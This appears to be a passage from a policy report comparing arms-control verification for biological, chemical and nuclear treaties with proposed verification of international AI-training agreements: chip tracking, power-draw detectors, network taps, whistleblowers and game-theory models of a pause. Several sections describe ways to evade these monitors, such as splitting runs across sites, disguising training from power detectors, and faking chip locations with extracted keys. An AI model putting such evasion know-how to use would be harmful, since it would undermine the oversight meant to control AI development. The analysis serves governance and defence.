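The BWC also defines what it bans by purpose. Members may not make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, nor may they make or keep the means to deliver them as weapons. But the treaty has no schedules, compulsory declarations or inspectorate. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks, but in most years fewer than half have sent one.

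The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked him to review the 1989 procedures for these investigations, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

Governments accepted such a weak treaty partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies held in large stocks and would want proof that their rivals were giving up.

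The Soviet Union signed the BWC and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on weaponising anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of its sites also made real medicines, which helped disguise the weapons work.

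In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the laboratory, but nobody had the right to inspect it, and some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. Western governments learned the size of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, only in 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That year the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been among those who found the meat explanation plausible, led a team to the city. The team mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

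### The failed protocol

In 1995 members of the BWC began to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections. By 2001 they had a draft with compulsory declarations, visits to declared laboratories chosen at random, and investigations of suspected violations. That July the United States rejected it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the protocol has never been revived.

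American drug companies had opposed routine visits because a firm may spend years breeding a microbe that makes a drug efficiently, and an inspector could take a living sample on a swab. The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to study defences against it. Inspectors would have struggled to tell this kind of work from a weapons programme, so the transparency–security trade-off was severe for the government as well as for the companies.

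American chemical manufacturers, by contrast, had advised the CWC's negotiators, hosted trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify. They wanted to distance their industry from poison gas. They also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the CWC restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

BWC members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to consider stronger measures. Its mandate, read out at the UN's *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026), includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in a passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

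By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report, including nearly all of a list of topics for verification talks. So even if the group succeeds at its last session, due on 7–11 December 2026, the result would be further discussion of verification and no inspectors. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

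### Can anyone verify a biological ban?

Sceptics have serious reasons to doubt that inspections would work for biological weapons. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, but a few germs in a vial can multiply into a weapon within weeks, and a laboratory can sterilise its equipment before inspectors arrive. A positive sample may prove little, because anthrax occurs naturally in soil and vaccine researchers have good reasons to keep it. Thousands of laboratories own suitable equipment, and if inspectors visited some of them and found nothing, a state that was cheating could wrongly appear to comply.

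The reply is that a state needs much more than a vial to fight a war with germs. It has to produce them in quantity, test how they spread through the air, fill munitions and train people to use them, and those activities leave traces. In the mid-1990s UN inspectors in Iraq compared import records with its hospitals' needs and found tonnes of bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not explain. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, a month before the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed more of the programme. British and American experts who toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw aerosol test chambers and left convinced that the work was offensive, despite their hosts' evasions.

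Both examples make inspections look somewhat more effective than they are. The inspectors in Iraq had powers that no country would accept unless it had lost a war, and the visitors to Biopreparat had a defector's account to guide them. Still, the examples show that inspections can expose a large state programme. Inspections would be much less effective against a small one, and better tools are making small programmes more dangerous. The chair of the BWC talks opened the August session by pointing to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

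### Why one treaty got inspectors

Chemical inspectors had tonnes of material to look for and could expect to find it, which partly explains why only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors. Detectability can't be the whole explanation, because supporters of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 thought imperfect checks were worth having.

Timing mattered as well. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not have admitted inspectors under any treaty. Negotiators finished the CWC 20 years later, after the Soviets had accepted missile inspections. The biological protocol reached its decisive stage under a new American administration that distrusted such agreements. American chemical firms also supported the CWC, which gave senators a commercial reason to accept its inspections, while drug companies warned them about inspections under the biological protocol.

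Inspectors deserve less credit for disarmament than the tonnage destroyed suggests. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, before the CWC existed, and Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Inspectors made it safer for each to carry out a decision it already favoured. Biological weapons have not spread widely even without inspectors. CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit for this, though many states may never have wanted such weapons. Inspectors matter most when a government would like to cheat. Both the Soviet Union and Syria cheated, but Syria, which was subject to inspection, first had to give up 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons.

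### AI between chemistry and biology

AI inspections would mostly take place at private companies, as in the chemical and drug industries. AI developers' secrets are more like a drug company's than a chemical company's, because someone who steals a model's weights has the product itself, as does someone who steals a production microbe. AI developers may therefore fight inspections, as the drug companies did, unless they get something in return. The CWC offered access to markets, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible equivalent. If the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

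AI also resembles biology after training ends, because its knowledge is easy to copy. Once a dangerous model has leaked, people can run copies of it on far less hardware than it took to train, and counting chips cannot recover those copies.

AI training is closer to chemistry than to biology, because the largest runs depend on chips, which inspectors can count. These chips are scarcer than any industrial chemical, and biology has no comparable bottleneck. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, much as the CWC leaves out plants below its tonnage thresholds. But better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a threshold set in chips becomes less effective over time, while a tonne of sarin remains as deadly as it was in 1997. As more of the dangerous work falls below the threshold, checking an AI agreement will become more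 like checking the BWC. Governments that want inspectors would therefore do better to admit them while training still needs large data centres.

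## How an AI agreement could be checked

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because few companies make advanced ones and large training runs use many of them together in buildings that need a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues considered other inputs less suitable for tracking because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors would have to search far more intrusively to find them.

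### The size of a training run

Consider a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit, on 10,000 H100s. Assume that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and that the developer gets 40% of this in practice. The cluster then does 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

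An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling double that figure, a cluster of 10,000 chips draws up to 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s at one site | 29 days | 14 MW |
| 4,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast and using 1.5 times the power | 29 days | 8.4 MW |
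| 1,000 H100s at one site | 289 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, at half the efficiency | 58 days | 0.7 MW per site |

Newer chips make a training run smaller and harder to detect. Splitting the run across several sites makes detection harder still, because each site may use no more power than an ordinary commercial building. The table assumes that slow links between sites halve the efficiency, but better methods would reduce this loss. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

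### From declaration to cross-checking

Checking would begin with owners of large clusters declaring where their chips are and what they use them for. Locations are less sensitive than uses, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full account of how a developer uses its chips would include model weights, training data and code, so the developer would submit it to a secured computer rather than to a foreign official.

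Inspectors would then count the declared chips and track new ones from the factory. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. In a more technical method, each chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

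Companies are already trying such tools against smuggling. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and the company will require it of "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring location tracking for exported advanced chips. A House committee passed it in 2026, and senators included a companion version in their defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export checks as a trial run for later agreements. Checking a treaty would be harder, though, because a government breaking it could control the data centre and everyone in it, whereas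 a smuggler has to deceive Nvidia. Beijing also has little reason to trust a tool that an American company runs.

The next step is to look for undeclared sites. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and suppliers of specialised equipment have records of their customers. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements because a state could disguise a data centre, but doing so costs money and involves contractors who may reveal it.

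Inspectors at the declared sites would rerun random samples of the reported work to check that it is real. The sample can be small. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that if one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records. Inspectors would also test whether the declared models comply, for example by running safety evaluations on them.

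Compute accounting checks whether a site's chips could have done undeclared work, which rerunning the declared work cannot show. It compares the total computing work that the declarations explain with what the chips could have done. If the difference is small, the site had too little spare capacity for a banned run.

How much computation can safely go unaccounted for depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of it, the remaining 5% is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is too little for one run of 10²⁵ FLOP but enough for six runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Rough measurements may therefore be good enough for a limit near the frontier but useless for a strict one.

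Finally, governments would compare these findings with reports from spies and whistleblowers. Every step needs to work reasonably well, because a violator will pick the easiest way around the rules. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching hidden work at declared sites but only a 20% chance of finding a secret site, a careful violator would use a secret site and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

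### The six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, propose six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all these steps alone, so using several would provide backup.

Security features inside the chips offer the most direct view of what the chips are doing. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could be written to make the chip keep signed records of its work. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other, so an inspector could test a model without seeing it. Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced versions, and the UK government's AI Security Institute used existing ones in a pilot of confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

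These features could not yet be relied on against a hostile state when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. Five years earlier, a graduate student with a laptop had broken an Intel security component that held a high certification. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in hardware after it is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This layer would probably take the longest to build, since rival governments would have to agree on a design and then wait for the new chips to replace those in use.

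Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it against the declared work. Governments could buy some versions from suppliers they trust and attach them to existing machines. Capturing all the traffic would require redesigned networking hardware, and inspectors could not read encrypted traffic without the key. Researchers still need a reliable way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a related device in less than two years, before fitting it to existing chips.

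Analogue sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as the power a chip draws, and supply the readings for compute accounting. Inspectors might need a sensor on every chip to keep the margin of error small, which would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. This layer also needs a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers there, while the inspected side would control everything that left the building. The cluster could process large amounts of secret data and release only a verdict. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects a scheme like this, with special hardware in data centres and one mutually verified facility, to be possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort.

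Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Employees would see some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make the employees harder to silence. Governments could also offer rewards and anonymity. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and an engineer who reports his own government to a rival may go to prison. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train the AI systems that do this work to report violations, although someone could remove that training.

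Inspectors have long used interviews, which could catch employees who do not intend to confess but give inconsistent answers. Governments could limit the questions to protect other secrets. How well interviews work depends on how well people lie. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies monitor other states with or without an agreement. Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA have often learned of violations from these agencies. But other states cannot easily check an agency's claims, as the dispute over Iraq's weapons showed.

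The value of combining these layers depends on how independent they are. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance. A state skilled enough to defeat one layer may be able to defeat the others, which would make the real figure lower. But tampering with chips or sensors takes people who might talk, and this raises the chance of detection somewhat.

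### Access today or better hardware later

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, whereas most of the methods in their report need years of research. One of their examples is a limit on the connections leaving a group of chips, which inspectors could check by looking at the cables, without seeing any code. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but far too slow to take part efficiently in a large distributed training run.

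*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier could finish its 29-day run between two monthly inspections, so the inspectors would need to leave cameras or connection limits in place.

Access is also politically difficult. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders strongly want an agreement, and they substitute access for technology. States have refused such access when inspectors might learn other secrets. AMC Insights (2026) found that in past agreements the parties most often inspected each other. Under an AI agreement, that would mean letting American and Chinese officials into each other's most valuable buildings.

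The crudest option is to shut down data centres. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a pause on training today would probably require this, along with inspectors and satellites. He is not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but the reasoning is sound. An idle data centre is much easier to check than one that serves customers and may also be training a model. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen, which would make an agreement easier to accept.

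*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the more ambitious approach. Each AI chip would have a "guarantee processor" beside it, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could confirm what the chip had done and restrict what it did next.

Both rivals would have to trust the processor's design. They could adapt an existing design or create a new one together, justifying every choice to each other. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. International staff would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. Testing one in every thousand would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Governments would also need a register of AI chips without the processor, so that nobody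 could assemble them into a secret cluster.

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the hardware reports what the chips do and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the hardware also blocks whatever the rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game-theory model to argue that comprehensive agreements of this sort could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

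A ruleset should prevent a sudden breakout better than a verification-based agreement. A government that abandoned a verification-based agreement could begin a banned run at once, and its rivals would have to react before it finished. Under a ruleset, it would first have to defeat the enclosures or obtain other chips. But the same power makes a ruleset harder to accept, because whoever controls the updates might be able to cripple another country's computers. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring several approvers to agree on each update and keeping a baseline set of rules as a fallback. The model treats actions and outcomes as all-or-nothing, so it is of little use for assessing slow erosion through small violations.

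### What the tests have found

Researchers began testing some of these ideas in 2026, mainly by measuring electricity. In two early tests, software learned to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions) and was right 97% and 98% of the time. Its detection rate fell to as low as 43% when the researchers disguised the training in ways the software had not seen.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid this problem by training a detector only on permitted work. He clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained AI training, including training he had disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm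 in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Those are excellent results for one chip, but the false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the permitted work, the detector could later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Testing the detector on known training exposes only some of these failures. The models in the experiment were tiny by commercial standards, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat this detector.

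A meter at the building's power input would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the detector still identified at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day.

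In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. That would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days, giving inspectors more time to notice. The main reservation is that the power readings came from a simulation, not a real data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computing a given power reading allows, a separate problem that matters more for compute accounting.

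Work on network taps is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and take a digital fingerprint of everything that passes. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, but they could later ask the operator to send the data behind some of them to a secure facility for checking. The tap would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out through the monitored cables, though it would not stop the run itself. The designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts.

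Two companies describe their pilots in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a system that uses network taps and reruns work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is running a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break the checks and will publish its failures and successes. Neither company reports results there, and both stand to gain if the field grows. IFP has proposed a much larger step, building a fully verifiable data centre.

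### The sceptics' case

Smugglers and other buyers have already moved many chips out of sight. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If inspectors missed a tenth of them, and those chips were as fast as H100s, the missing 45,000 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under a week. In one place, they would draw about 63 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Spread across many sites, they would be less efficient and need more people. Old chips also matter less as new ones outpace them, though better algorithms partly offset this by making old ones more useful.

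Baker and colleagues accept, partly because of such algorithms, that no regime can hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and prepare defences before others can build the same thing. This is reasonable for threats that can be defended against, such as some cyber-attacks, but much less reassuring to anyone who fears superintelligence, against which there may be no defence.

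Inference is also hard to verify. A developer that already has a powerful model can do harm by running it, and a small deployment could use less power than a sensor's margin of error. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside closely guarded data centres and monitoring every copy there. That could work for new models whose developers have protected them from the start, but not for models that anyone can download.

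In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, doubt that the nuclear precedent applies to AI. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, whereas AI is digital and advances quickly, sometimes in small laboratories. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will be harmful. The power tests partly answer this objection, because electric current is a physical quantity that both sides can measure. But the tests show only that a chip is training something, and inspectors would still need good evaluations to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous.

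Research on algorithms is the hardest activity to check. A team can work out a better training method with a modest number of chips, and the result may fit in a short document. Meters and chip counts would not detect such research, so a treaty that restricted it, as the MIRI draft does, would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

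## Violations, responses and withdrawal

No world authority can make a powerful state keep a treaty. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The International Court of Justice has no police to enforce its decisions. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The American government rejected the judgment, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

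A powerful state therefore keeps a treaty mainly because it expects to lose by breaking it. Its rival has to notice the violation in time and be able and willing to respond in a way that hurts. Reputation may also help, since other governments are wary of signing with a known cheat. The law adds little beyond the Vienna Convention's rule that if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a serious breach, the other can suspend or end the treaty. Three nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow ended in different ways, and each time the response to a violation depended on what both governments still wanted from the agreement.

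### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each country could defend two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Large radars could guide a nationwide defence and took years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards.

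In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration called it a violation. (The Soviets seem to have chosen the site largely to save money, because a legal one in the far north would have meant building on permafrost.)

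Neither side left the treaty. The Soviet Union let American members of Congress visit the radar in 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards. The United States said it would not conclude START, the agreement on long-range weapons then under negotiation, until the radar was gone. In September 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle it, and the next month their foreign minister admitted to parliament that the radar had broken the treaty.

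The United States could argue for six years over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk because the radar was visible from space and useless until finished. It could also withhold the START arms reduction treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted.

The ABM Treaty ended later without any violation. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake, yet five months later it signed a new treaty with him on warhead numbers. Leaving did have consequences for the United States, but they came slowly and left both countries with fewer limits on their weapons. The day after the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple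 warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

### A missile and its range

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres indefinitely, but it provided for inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729.

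The treaty allowed longer-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence officials eventually said they thought Russia had used this exception to fly the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. A developer could similarly evade a compute cap by splitting a large training run into parts that each stay under the limit.

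Accused of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia said its missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and countered that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission met but settled neither complaint. The United States sanctioned two Russian manufacturers in 2017, with no effect. When Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister in January 2019, American officials replied that a static display could not show the missile's range. The United States gave six months' notice in February, left the treaty in August, and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile about two weeks later.

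Ending the treaty was a weak penalty because neither government valued it as much as it once had. Russian officials had complained for years that Russia's neighbours could build such missiles while Russia could not, and American officials had the same complaint about China.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020 and they never resumed.

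In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but promised to respect the treaty's caps. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts his argument that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. It responded by withholding its own data and notifications and offered to resume sharing them if Russia did the same, but Russia did not return.

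For the treaty's last three years, both governments said they were keeping to its limits, and each had only its own intelligence to check the other's claim. The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

Putin had offered to keep the caps for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Axios reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman answered that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

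### What has replaced New START

By early December 2026, no agreement had replaced New START's limits. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration. Only the last point concerns nuclear weapons. According to the official text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that no country can win a nuclear war and none should ever fight one. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text contains no numerical limits, dates or verification measures, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

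The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect talks soon. He also wanted any security deal to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations were planned, according to the Russian agency Bashinform. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the promise of a dialogue "woefully insufficient". He noted that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

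China's position may have softened slightly. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

Some of the more modest Cold War arrangements have survived. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run risk reduction centres around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Russia that the American defensive alert was not aimed at it. These measures have probably lasted because they require little of either side and neither gains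 much by breaking them. An AI hotline might outlast a cap on AI training for the same reason.

### How long a pause could hold

States could tolerate arguing for five or six years over a radar or a missile because those weapons changed the balance of power slowly. With AI, they could have far less time to settle a dispute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research.

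If the follower secretly resumes, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows. Absorption supplies 81% of its progress at first. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to absorb, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The leader's time to respond is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme.

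In the example, compute doubles every six months, which shortens this window even if both countries obey the agreement. A government that cheats in the second year has more chips than one that cheats in the first, but has the same gap to close.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his example each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out unanswered gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. The only penalty is that a rival that discovers the breakout in time also resumes development, so both are back in the race with 1.0. If q is the chance of discovery within the window, cheating does not pay when

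2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q, which means q ≥ 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%.

Gan treats discoveries as random events that monitoring produces at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one discovery in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance therefore requires m to be at least 0.383 / w, which doubles if the window is halved.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months. In general, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating.

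| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Each country's gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9. If the agreement also requires both countries to do the same safety research, with verification, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the safety research, extends it to month 31.8. After that the game no longer applies, but cooperation does not break down at that point. The example's pause is due to end at month 36, so a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before its rival resumed work on schedule.

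Other changes shorten the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date comes earlier, in month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation fails from the start. Cooperation also fails at the original monitoring cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument. He also says that no evidence guides the value he gives to controlling AI. Different numbers would change the dates, but the window would still shrink while compute grows. In the model, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking, though in practice better algorithms could still shorten it.

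A 32% chance of discovery is also a weak deterrent. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. By the same formula, each country would lose about 5.2 if the chance of discovery were 90% at the start of the pause, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

The example also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a leader that has paused. But in Gan's own simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. A breakout would therefore be worthwhile only if the follower could use a temporary lead, for instance to carry out a cyber-attack.

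A more troubling difficulty is that the penalty, restarting the race, hurts both countries, so a government that greatly fears the race may prefer to do nothing. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with those of his original scenario, in which racing from the start brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first. It becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made racing less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

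The model counts monitoring as a financial cost and leaves out the transparency–security trade-off. More intensive monitoring would probably expose more secrets, so its burden could rise faster than the table shows and end cooperation sooner. Gan also assumes that every discovery is true and public, but at Krasnoyarsk both governments could see the radar and still disagreed for years about what it was for. However, the model covers only a single round of decisions, and governments that expected to renew a pause several times would have more to lose by cheating.

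### Lifting the limits on purpose

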